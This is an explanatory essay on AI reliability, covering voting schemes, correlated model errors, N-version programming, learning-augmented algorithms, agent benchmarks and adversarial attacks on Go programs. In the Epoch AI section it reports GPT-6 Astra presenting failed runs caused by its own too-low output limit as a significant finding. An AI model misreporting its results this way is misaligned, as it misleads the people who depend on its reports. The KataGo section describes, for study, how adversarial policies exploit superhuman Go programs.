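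Giving each call more moves would have cost far more. If a model errs on one move in 1,000 and makes 10,000 moves in one answer, only about one answer in 22,000 will be entirely right. Most of the wrong answers will differ from one another, so the system would have to pay for a huge number of answers before one built up a lead.

MAKER also discarded answers that were badly formatted or longer than 750 tokens. About one in 10 answers over roughly 700 tokens were wrong, compared with about one in 1,000 shorter ones. Discarding answers this way hardly changed the average error rate, but reduced the number of moves on which the first two votes were both wrong.

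### Why the puzzle suited voting

By the rule of three, a million correct moves in a row suggest an error rate below about one in 350,000. That is good evidence about this puzzle, but the puzzle is unusually suitable for this method in several ways.

The most important limitation is that MAKER did not have to work out a plan. Every prompt contained a strategy that works for any even number of discs, and Cognizant describes the result as "flawless execution of a known plan". Since a short program could do the same, the experiment tested only reliability on long tasks. The moves were also about equally easy, and the team knew the right answers in advance, so it could measure the error rate before paying for the full run.

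The puzzle is also easy to divide, because each call needs to know only where the discs are and which one moved last. Passing work between agents is harder when they have to explain what they have done and what remains. *Decomposition Buys Integrity, Not Yield* (2026) examined 1,642 records of multi-agent systems at work, covering seven frameworks and five models, and found misalignment between agents in 53.3% of them. Some of these records involved only a few handovers.

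Finally, each move has one right answer, so two correct votes always match. Five good route planners might return five different routes under 120 kilometres, and none would get a second vote. *DIANOIA* (2026) found a similar problem with code, where many programs can be correct. Voting among five samples raised the score on a standard set of programming tasks by only two percentage points. For code and delivery routes, testing each answer is more useful than counting identical ones.

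Meyerson and colleagues tested a version of their system that decides how to divide the task. Some agents split a multiplication into simpler parts, others solve the parts, and others vote on the splits and the solutions. With enough votes, it solved every five-digit multiplication in the test and about 95% of the six-digit ones. Multiplication has known methods and a single right answer, but finding a new plan may involve steps on which no answer gets a reliable majority.

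### Steps that a model usually gets wrong

The calculations so far assume that votes are independent. Suppose instead that all the voters fail together on 0.1% of steps. Even if they never err on the other steps, the system completes 1,000 steps correctly only about 37% of the time (0.999¹⁰⁰⁰), however many voters it has. For a million steps, the chance is practically zero.

MAKER came close to this problem on move 10,241, which took 18 votes to settle. The right move was to put disc 2 on disc 13. Several answers instead moved disc 13 onto disc 14, because the model had read one peg's list of discs from the wrong end and mistaken the bottom disc for the top one. The right answer was slightly more popular and eventually won. If the wrong answer had been more popular, extra votes would have made it more likely to win.

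For example, suppose each vote is right only 40% of the time and there is one wrong alternative. The right answer has a 23% chance of winning if the required lead is three votes, and less than a 2% chance if it is ten.

Pushkin and Abbé (2026), in *LEAD*, found a puzzle where this happens. In Checkers Jumping, n red pieces and n blue pieces in a row swap sides, which takes (n + 1)² − 1 moves. They gave models the strategy, asked for one move at a time, and used MAKER's voting rule, but did not discard suspicious answers. OpenAI's o4-mini solved the puzzle in 76% of runs with 11 pieces on each side (143 moves), but in only 16% with 12 (168 moves).

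On most moves, o4-mini made almost no mistakes, but on a few it was wrong more than half the time. In those cases it usually chose a legal move but left out a piece when writing down the new position, because the row contained a long block of identical letters. This mistake is less likely in the Towers of Hanoi, where each disc has its own number. A system can therefore succeed at a million moves of one puzzle and fail at 168 moves of another, and the average error rate per move does not explain the difference.

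Asking a model to predict a hard move from an earlier position can make it more accurate. GPT-5.2 got its hardest move in one version of the puzzle right 50% of the time when it started from the position just before that move. When it started two or three moves earlier and predicted several moves ahead, it got the same move right every time. Pushkin and Abbé's method uses such predictions whenever the ordinary votes disagree. It raised o4-mini's success rate with 12 pieces from 16% to 56%, but used more than four times as many tokens. The method still relies on disagreement to reveal a hard move, so it can miss a mistake that every vote shares.

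### Twenty-seven programs for one task

Using different solvers should make shared mistakes less common. Engineers have tried this with ordinary software since the 1970s through *N-version programming*, in which several teams write programs to the same specification and the system takes the majority output. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) notes that interest has revived now that language models can write extra versions cheaply.

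Knight and Leveson's *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* describes the best-known test of the idea. They had 27 students at two American universities each write a program for a simple anti-missile system, and told them not to discuss the work with one another. Each program had to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor. The researchers accepted a program only after it passed 200 random tests, then ran all 27 on a million more.

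Six of the programs never failed, and 23 were right on more than 99.9% of tests. But two or more programs failed on the same test 1,255 times, about ten times the roughly 126 expected if failures were independent. On two tests, eight programs failed at once. One program from Virginia and one from California failed together 325 times, compared with about two expected if their failures were independent.

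Some of these failures came from the same misunderstanding. Four programmers compared the cosines of two angles instead of the angles themselves, which gives the same answer in exact arithmetic but not always when a computer rounds numbers. Others, when testing whether three points lie on a straight line, remembered only one of the two arrangements in which they do. About half of all the faults involved more than one program. Knight and Leveson suggest that some parts of a problem may be harder than others, so different people make mistakes in the same places.

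Voting would still have helped a great deal. Their published counts let us calculate the average result for all 2,925 possible teams of three programs, counting a team as wrong when at least two members fail. The average program fails on about 700 tests in a million and the average team on about 37, a 19-fold improvement. If failures were independent, however, the team would fail on only about one test in a million, so an engineer who assumed independence would overestimate the system's reliability by a factor of more than 30.

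Supporters of N-version programming disputed the experiment, and Knight and Leveson, in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, accused some of them of misdescribing it. The original paper had said that the result might not extend to other programs and that voting could still be worthwhile, but that reliability estimates had to allow for shared failures. Shared failures are hard to measure when the target failure rate is extremely low. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, argue that no experiment can justify assuming independence at the level of reliability that aircraft need.

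### Do language models make the same mistakes?

Different language models often make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of hundreds of models to multiple-choice questions. In one collection of 71 models, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, while random wrong answers would match a third of the time. In another collection, with 349 models and more options per question, the figures were 42% and 13%.

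Models from the same company, or with the same basic design, had more mistakes in common. More accurate models also tended to share mistakes, even when their makers and designs differed. The best models available may therefore overlap most in their remaining errors, which would make it harder to build a nearly perfect system by combining them.

In a test from October 2026, *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that when models got a question wrong, 87% of them on average chose the same wrong option. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one of the 15 was right on 98.4%, so a perfect checker could have reached that score. The vote couldn't, because the right answer was often in the minority.

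Some apparent shared mistakes may be errors in the test. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) found 160 questions, out of more than 12,000, that all 37 models in its sample got wrong. On one of them, all 37 chose the same answer. They may have learned the same misconception from similar training data, or the answer key may be wrong.

The overlap also depends on the task. In Checkers Jumping, Pushkin and Abbé found that different models had trouble with largely different moves, so a mixed group might do better there than repeated votes from one model. The voters also need to answer separately. *On the Reliability of Networks of AI Agents* (2026) proves results about agents that check one another's work, and treats MAKER as an example of the same principle. Its theory leaves out debates between models, because a model's arguments can be persuasive but wrong.

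### Falling back on a proven method

Disagreement between solvers can be useful even when nobody knows which is right. Knight and Leveson describe the Airbus A310, in which two different programs controlled the slats and flaps on the wings. If their outputs differed by more than a set amount, the system disconnected and the crew could land safely with backup procedures. A Swedish railway system turned its signals red when its two programs disagreed. Both systems could abstain in this way, but neither could detect a mistake that both programs made.

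A route planner doesn't have to stop, because a method with a proven guarantee is available. The dispatcher can run a learned planner alongside the method of Christofides and Serdyukov, discard any route that misses an address, and send the van on the shorter of the remaining routes. The van gets an excellent route whenever the learned planner finds one, and even if that planner produces nonsense, the route is at most 1.5 times as long as the shortest possible, provided the distances obey the triangle rule. The dispatcher doesn't need to know how the learned planner works, and distribution shift does not affect the guarantee.

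The same idea can limit running time. If a computer alternates between a learned solver and a conventional one, as universal search does with all programs, it takes about twice as long as the faster of the two.

These combinations work because the system can compare complete solutions before anyone acts on them. Many problems don't allow this because each choice has to be made before the relevant facts are known. Computer scientists call methods for such problems *online algorithms*.

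### Renting or buying skis

In the standard example, a skier can rent skis for $1 a day or buy them for $100, but doesn't know how many days the season will last. A skier who knew would buy at once if the season lasted 100 days or more, and otherwise rent throughout. Without knowing, the skier can rent for 99 days and buy on day 100. The total is then at most $199, and never more than twice the lowest possible cost.

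Suppose a learned model predicts the length of the season. A skier who trusts it completely will buy on the first day or never. If the model predicts a short season but the season continues, the skier keeps renting, and the total rent has no upper limit. If it predicts a long season but the season ends after one day, the skier has paid $100 instead of $1.

In *Improving Online Algorithms via ML Predictions* (2024), Purohit, Svitkina and Kumar give a safer rule, which they first published in 2018. The skier chooses a number λ between 0 and 1, where a smaller λ means more trust in the prediction. If the model predicts at least 100 days, the skier buys on day 100λ. If it predicts fewer, the skier waits until day 100/λ to buy. With λ = 0.5, these are days 50 and 200.

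| Predicted season | Actual season | Skier's cost | Best possible cost | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 days or more | 100 days or more | $149 | $100 | 1.49 |
| 100 days or more | 50 days | $149 | $50 | 2.98 |
| under 100 days | 60 days | $60 | $60 | 1 |
| under 100 days | 200 days or more | $299 | $100 | 2.99 |

The cost is at most 1 + λ times the best possible when the prediction is right (the method's *consistency*) and at most 1 + 1/λ times when it is wrong (its *robustness*). A smaller λ means more trust in the prediction. The limits are 1.5 and 3 at λ = 0.5, and 1.1 and 11 at λ = 0.1. At λ = 1 both are 2, which is the guarantee without any prediction.

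A skier who uses λ = 0.5 therefore accepts a worse limit when the prediction is wrong, 3 instead of 2, in exchange for a better limit when it is right. Judged by these limits alone, this choice is better on average if the prediction is right more than two-thirds of the time.

No rule that buys on a fixed day can improve both limits. Suppose the model predicts a long season and the skier rents for a fraction λ of 100 days before buying. If the prediction is right, the skier pays 1 + λ times the lowest possible cost. If the season ends on the day of the purchase, the skier has paid about $100λ in rent and $100 for the skis, when renting throughout would have cost about $100λ. The skier then pays 1 + 1/λ times the lowest possible cost. Buying earlier therefore lowers the first ratio but raises the second.

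Choosing the day at random helps on average. *Optimal Robustness-Consistency Trade-offs for Learning-Augmented Online Algorithms* (2020) gives the limits for a randomised rule, which are about 1.27 and 2.54 at λ = 0.5 when skis cost many times the daily rent.

### Other problems, and the limit of the method

Researchers have applied the same approach to other decisions under uncertainty. A computer's cache, for example, holds a few items in fast memory and sometimes has to remove one to make room for a new one. The best item to remove is the one the computer will need again last, which a learned model can try to predict. An older method called Marker uses no predictions and has a proven limit on how often the computer will look for an item it has removed. Combined versions use predictions only to choose among the items Marker would allow them to remove, so a similar limit holds even when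 the predictions are useless.

*Online Algorithms for Multi-shop Ski Rental with Machine Learned Advice* (2020) covers skiers who choose between shops with different prices and may have predictions from several models. *Learning-augmented Online Algorithm for Two-level Ski-rental Problem* (2024) covers a choice between renting, buying single items and buying a package. Each problem needs its own proof because the designer must find out how far the system can follow a bad prediction before the loss becomes too large.

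Fallback can't guarantee more than ordinary algorithms can. A robustness guarantee has to hold for every prediction, including one that is always zero. A program could supply that prediction itself, without a learned model, and would then be an ordinary algorithm with the same guarantee. The worst-case limits on algorithms therefore also apply to the combined system. If the learned model runs in polynomial time, so does the combination, and NP-hardness limits it like any other polynomial-time algorithm.

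The delivery van's learned planner may find a route under 120 kilometres almost every day, but when the shortest route is 97 kilometres, the fallback guarantees only a route of at most 145.5. When air fares break the triangle rule, no fast fallback can guarantee a cost within a constant ratio of the cheapest tour unless P equals NP.

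## How reliably do current AI systems solve hard problems?

AI systems can now do many tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, and their average scores are rising quickly. They still often fail at difficult work, and users can't easily tell in advance which tasks they will fail. Most of the evidence concerns *agents*, systems in which a language model uses tools such as a web browser and takes many steps towards a goal.

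### Four dimensions of reliability

An average score hides the difference between an agent that always fails on the same tasks and one that fails at random. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, therefore measured reliability separately from accuracy. They took four dimensions from fields such as aviation and nuclear power:

- *Consistency* is whether an agent gets the same result when it repeats a task.
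- *Robustness* is whether it still succeeds when a tool fails, data arrive in a new format, or the user words the request differently.
- *Predictability* is whether its stated confidence matches how often it succeeds.
- *Safety*, in a narrow sense, is how often it breaks a rule, such as by refunding the wrong amount, and how much harm this does.

Researchers tested 15 models that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic released between early 2024 and mid-2026. The newest included GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. Agents running these models attempted 165 tasks from GAIA, a test of general assistants that involves web browsing and file handling, and 26 airline customer-service tasks from τ-bench. The researchers left out τ-bench's other 24 airline tasks because earlier work had found errors in them. Each agent tried every task five times. The researchers then reworded the instructions, renamed data fields,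 and made tools fail 20% of the time.

Accuracy rose substantially over 24 months of releases, but overall reliability improved only a little. The reliability gain was moderate in customer service and very small on GAIA. Agents that could solve a task often did not solve it consistently. They usually coped well with broken tools, but many did worse when someone rephrased the request.

Other measures improved more. Recent models broke fewer rules, and their average confidence was closer to their actual success rate. But abstention depends on a model giving higher confidence to the tasks it gets right than to the ones it gets wrong. On GAIA, recent models were not noticeably better at this, and some of the newest were worse.

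The finding about overall reliability depends partly on how Rabanser and colleagues define reliability. If an agent succeeds in a fraction p of its runs at a task, its outcome consistency is (2p − 1)². An agent that succeeds in all five of its runs, or fails in all five, scores 1, while one that succeeds in four scores 0.36. Suppose one route planner always solves the same 80% of instances, and another solves every instance in four runs out of five. The first scores 1 and the second 0.36, but a dispatcher who can check the routes would prefer the second, because repeated runs would solve almost every instance. Consistency matters more when nobody can check the result or undo the action.

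The overall score also falls if an agent takes different steps or uses different amounts of computing to reach the same correct answer. Most models scored close to the maximum for coping with broken tools and new data formats, which left little room for improvement. And 26 customer-service tasks are a small sample. The results for rewording and for confidence on GAIA are harder to dismiss, because both concern whether a user can rely on the answer.

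### Task lengths at 50% and 80% success

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, measures how long a task an agent can complete. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* covers more than a hundred tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. METR first estimates how long each task takes a skilled person who is new to the project. It then fits a curve to each agent's results. If t is the human time, the curve gives the probability of success as

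1 / (1 + (t/h)ᵇ),

where h is the *50% time horizon*, the task length at which the agent should succeed half the time, and b determines how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. The 80% horizon is the length at which the same curve gives 80%. Neither figure is the time the agent itself takes, which is usually much shorter.

The 80% horizon is always far below the 50% one. METR first estimated the horizons of Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released in November 2025, at 4 hours 49 minutes for 50% and 27 minutes for 80%. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* reports that a later version of the test puts the same model's 50% horizon at about 4.9 hours, with a plausible range of 2.7 to 10.4 hours.

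More recent figures are less certain because the tasks have become too easy. METR's first estimate for Claude Opus 4.6, in February 2026, was about 14.5 hours, with a plausible range of 6 to 98 hours. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) notes that even the enlarged set has relatively few tasks that the latest models fail, and METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) calls the set nearly saturated. In May 2026 METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview but warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. When Metavert read METR's data in October, it found no later update, so there were no figures for the models released since.

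### A constant failure rate

The philosopher Toby Ord proposed a simple explanation for these curves in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025). Suppose an agent has the same chance of failing in each minute that a task would take a human, and never recovers from a failure. Small errors then compound continuously, so the agent's success rate halves each time the task gets longer by a fixed amount, much as a radioactive material decays.

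If the 50% horizon is h, the model predicts an 80% horizon of about 0.32h, a 90% horizon of 0.15h and a 99% horizon of 0.0145h. Ord found that the model fitted METR's early data fairly well, although human success fell more slowly on long tasks than it predicts. The table compares these predictions with the figures METR first published for three AI models.

| Model (release date) | 50% horizon | 80% horizon if failure rate is constant | 80% horizon from METR's curve |
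|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet (February 2025) | 59 minutes | 19 minutes | 15 minutes |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | 137 minutes | 44 minutes | 25 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | 289 minutes | 93 minutes | 27 minutes |

The prediction is close for the first model and more than three times too high for the third. From GPT-5 to Claude Opus 4.5, the 50% horizon doubled while the 80% horizon hardly changed. Both horizons have wide margins of error, and METR finds that their long-term trends are very similar, so comparing only two models may be misleading.

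A likely reason for the poor fit is that tasks of the same length differ greatly in difficulty. METR runs each task six times. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on about a third, and had mixed results on the rest. If every task at the 50% horizon had a 50% chance of success, only about 3% of tasks would give the same result all six times. Even with a perfect checker and many more attempts, GPT-5 might never solve some of the tasks it always failed.

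The large gap between the two horizons shows that an agent may solve many long tasks and still fail some short ones. A user who gives Claude Opus 4.5 only half-hour tasks like METR's should still expect it to fail about one in five.

The choice of curve matters even more at higher reliability. For Claude Opus 4.5, assuming a constant failure rate would give a 99% horizon of about four minutes, while METR's curve would give about seven seconds. METR publishes no 99% horizon because measuring one would require many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few broken tasks could distort the result. But it expects the true figure to follow a similar upward trend.

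The tasks are also tidier than most jobs, with clear instructions and automatic scoring. METR found that agents did worse on messier tasks and when people judged the work as a whole.

### The Remote Labor Index

The *Remote Labor Index* instead tests AI systems on real freelance projects. According to The Decoder, it has 240 projects, worth $144,000 in total, from 358 verified freelancers. Evaluators at the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit that developed the index with Scale Labs, compare each AI result with a paid professional's work. The *automation rate* is the share of projects where the AI's work is at least as good.

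In October 2025, the best agent reached 2.5%, or six projects. In July 2026, the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reported a rate of 15.8% for Claude Fable 5. In November, Anthropic published a rate of 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 at high effort.

| Published | Agent | Automation rate | Approximate number of projects |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | best at launch | 2.5% | 6 |
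| before July 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.2% | 10 |
| July 2026 | GPT-5.5 | 6.3% | 15 |
| July 2026 | Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.3% | 20 |
| July 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 15.8% | 38 |
| November 2026 | Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra | about 21% each | 50 each |
| November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 41.3% | 99 |

Chance explains little of this rise, since the margin of error for 99 projects out of 240 is only about six percentage points. Part of the rise may come from the software around the models, because the Center for AI Safety gave the July models stronger tools than earlier models had.

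At launch, the agents' work was of poor quality in about 46% of the projects they failed, and incomplete in about 36%. Some files were corrupted. A simple check can catch a missing or corrupted file, but a person usually has to judge whether a design is good enough for a client.

A customer who used Fable 5.2 for work like this would still have to reject or repair more than half of it. The rate also doesn't show whether the model would succeed on the same 99 projects if it tried again. Even a rate of 100% would not mean that AI could do whole jobs. Brand and Burnham (2026) point out in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* that projects in tests of this kind are well defined and relatively self-contained, whereas much of a job can consist of working out what needs doing.

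### Epoch AI's test on its own work

The research group Epoch AI tried to close part of this gap by giving AI models tasks its own staff do. Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that the first full round used six models and 11 tasks, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles. Epoch's staff judged the results with a *rubric*, a list of requirements they would apply to a colleague's work.

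In October 2026, the best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements on average. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) stress in *We tried to automate Epoch* that a task with a score of 65% is still a failure, because a manager would reject or revise the work.

In one research task, GPT-6 Astra set the output limit too low for the models it was testing, so 22% of runs produced no answer. It then presented these failures as an important finding about the models' abilities. A checker that confirmed only that the experiment had run and the numbers added up would have accepted this finding. In another task, Fable 5.1 received many examples of Epoch's house style and still produced a cluttered chart.

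Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, reports that in a second round in November, none of six models met the standard for employees on any task. Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, although the two roughly tie on Epoch's index of benchmark scores. Two Claude models met the standard for an outside contractor in analysing a data centre. In research tasks, the models tended to reuse existing ideas and settle for their first attempt. They also preferred their own work to better work by people, so having a model choose the best of several drafts may not help.

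Anthropic's best score rose by 17 points in a month, but the number of completed tasks stayed at zero. This can easily happen when a task has many requirements. If a task has 20 requirements and a model has an 82% chance of meeting each one, independently of the others, it will meet all 20 only about 2% of the time. To complete half of such tasks, it would need about a 97% chance of meeting each requirement.

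The zero also partly reflects how Epoch chose the tasks. Hong and colleagues removed a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 could usually produce an acceptable chart in one try, and Epoch now partly automates that step. Dropping tasks that models can already do lowers the measured success rate.

### One model, several scores

The tools around a model can matter as much as the model itself. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of interactive puzzles whose rules the player has to discover. Fortune (2026) reports that the Arc Prize Foundation, the organisation behind the puzzles, found that GPT-6 Astra scored 63% with the standard set of tools and 99.9% with a particularly powerful set. Each score applies only to that model with those tools, so a firm that buys the model and builds its own tools may get a different result.

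Scores also depend on how testers count refusals. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* describes tests of Claude Fable 5, which refuses some scientific questions because Anthropic's safeguards flag them as potentially dangerous. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, the model scored 93.2% when a second Claude model answered the questions it refused. When the testers counted refusals as failures, the score was 55.6%. Such refusals make the system less complete because it answers fewer questions, but they don't affect its soundness because they add no wrong answers.

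The same article reports much lower scores on Agents' Last Exam, a difficult test for agents. GPT-5.5 passed 23.8% of the tasks, and Fable 5 passed 22.8% of those it answered itself. These results are from mid-2026, and newer models may do better.

### Optimisation

Problems such as route planning allow a stricter comparison, because excellent conventional solvers exist and a program can score every answer. *FrontierCO*, published in 2025 by Shengyu Feng and colleagues, compared 16 learned solvers with the best conventional ones on eight kinds of problem, including routing, scheduling and choosing sites for facilities. Some of the learned solvers were neural networks trained on a particular problem, and others were language-model agents that wrote their own search programs. The test instances came from competitions and public collections, and the largest routing instances had 10 million stops.

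The conventional solvers were better overall, and their lead grew on the largest and most irregular instances. Learned methods did better in a few cases. Many earlier studies had reported better results for learned solvers because they used small, artificial instances like the ones in the training data. A network trained to route 100 random points may do badly on a real map with thousands of stops, which is a form of distribution shift.

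Language-model agents have improved greatly since then, as programming contests show. The Japanese company AtCoder runs contests in which participants write programs to find the best solution they can to a problem that is too hard to solve exactly. In July 2025, an OpenAI model came second in a ten-hour final, behind the Polish programmer Przemysław Dębiak. In December 2025, an agent from the company Sakana AI won one of the regular four-hour contests, ahead of more than 800 participants, at a cost of about $1,300. An earlier version had finished 21st and 154th in two contests that year.

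The winning agent wrote, tested and improved conventional search methods, and its program used simulated annealing. Such a contest therefore measures how well an agent designs a solver. People can analyse and test the finished program like any other.

A contest result gives little information about how bad the worst solution is, but a dispatcher can use a fallback method to guard against bad routes.

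### Superhuman Go programs that lose

An opponent in a game, unlike a delivery route, can adapt to exploit a planner's weaknesses. KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program, uses a neural network to guide its search, and it plays far better than any human. It learned mostly by playing millions of games against itself.

*Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) describes a program trained only to beat the Go program KataGo. The attacker was trained with less than 14% of the computing used to train KataGo. It won more than 99% of games against KataGo without search, and more than 97% against a version that searched deeply enough to be superhuman. Yet the attacker was generally a poor player and lost even to human amateurs.

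The attacker's most effective method is to lead KataGo to form a large ring of stones around one of the attacker's groups, then slowly surround the ring. KataGo treats the ring as safe until it is too late to save it, and loses all the stones at once. A reasonably good amateur would see the danger. The same method worked against other superhuman Go programs without further training of the attacker, and strong human players learned to use it. In early 2023, the researcher Kellin Pelrine, an amateur player, won 14 of 15 games against a top program without a computer's help during play.

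KataGo's developers added examples of such positions to its training, but the weakness persisted. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) then tested three defences, each against attackers trained to defeat it. *Nature* reported the attackers' results in July 2024.

| Defence | Games the new attacker won |
|---|---|
| Training on positions that people constructed by hand | 91% |
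| Repeated rounds of training against new attackers | 81% |
| A different type of neural network | 78% |

Some defences worked against known attacks, but each new attacker still beat the defended programs, usually with another variation on the ring. Tseng and colleagues conclude that these programs had not learned a general rule from the examples and that their training lacked variety.

Go should have been a favourable case, because the rules are exact, the program trains against a strong opponent, and success has a single clear measure. A language model handles far more kinds of input, so finding and removing all its weaknesses may be harder still.

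The attack also reveals a limit of ordinary testing. Positions of this kind are rare in normal games, so a tester could watch KataGo beat thousands of human players and correctly calculate a very low failure rate for similar games. That rate doesn't apply against an opponent who searches for a weakness and exploits it repeatedly. But KataGo's record doesn't show that people would always find such a flaw in other systems, since the attacker needed many practice games against it. A system whose operators limit access and watch for repeated failures would be harder to attack.

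### Will the remaining failures disappear?

One view is that failures decline steadily as models improve. MIT Sloan's *How will AI automation hit* (2026) summarises research that found broad, gradual improvement across many workplace tasks. Progress on a single task can be faster. According to Mantell and Stewart, the best models at first had trouble winning *Slay the Spire*, a strategy video game, but half a year later they won over 90% of their games at the basic difficulty.

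On the Remote Labor Index, the best agent's odds of completing a project successfully rose from about 1 to 39 (2.5%) in October 2025 to about 7 to 10 (41%) in November 2026, a 27-fold increase in 13 months. If the odds kept rising at that rate, the best agent would succeed on about 95% of these projects in December 2027 and 99.8% in January 2029. That rate isn't guaranteed to continue, since the remaining projects may be harder and evaluators may disagree about whether some work is good enough. Even if it did continue, an agent would not reach one failure in a million until about 2031.

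The other view is that some failures will persist and remain hard to predict. Mollick (2026), in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, writes that AI is still well behind people in important parts of many tasks, but that the gaps are harder to describe because they are no longer simple errors or hallucinations. It is also hard to write a check for failures that people cannot describe.

Much of the apparent persistence of failures comes from the way people build tests. When models master a task, testers replace it with a harder one, so a new benchmark will show many failures however good the models have become. Harder tests don't explain all the failures, though. Rabanser and colleagues gave old and new models the same tasks and found little progress in consistency, and in Go, further training on a known weakness failed to remove it.

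For ordinary tasks on which agents fail 10% or 50% of the time, the evidence suggests that they are steadily improving. The evidence is much weaker for very rare failures, because the tests are too small to detect them. A model that passes all 240 freelance projects could still fail on one in 80 similar projects. The KataGo results are evidence that a system with a high average score can still have a weakness that someone looking for its mistakes can find, and that several rounds of repair do not remove.

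Researchers could compare the two views more directly by giving successive models thousands of tasks that the models already solve almost every time, and counting the rare failures. They would need to check each task carefully, because if the answer key were wrong for one task in 500, a perfect model would score 99.8% and appear to have stopped improving.
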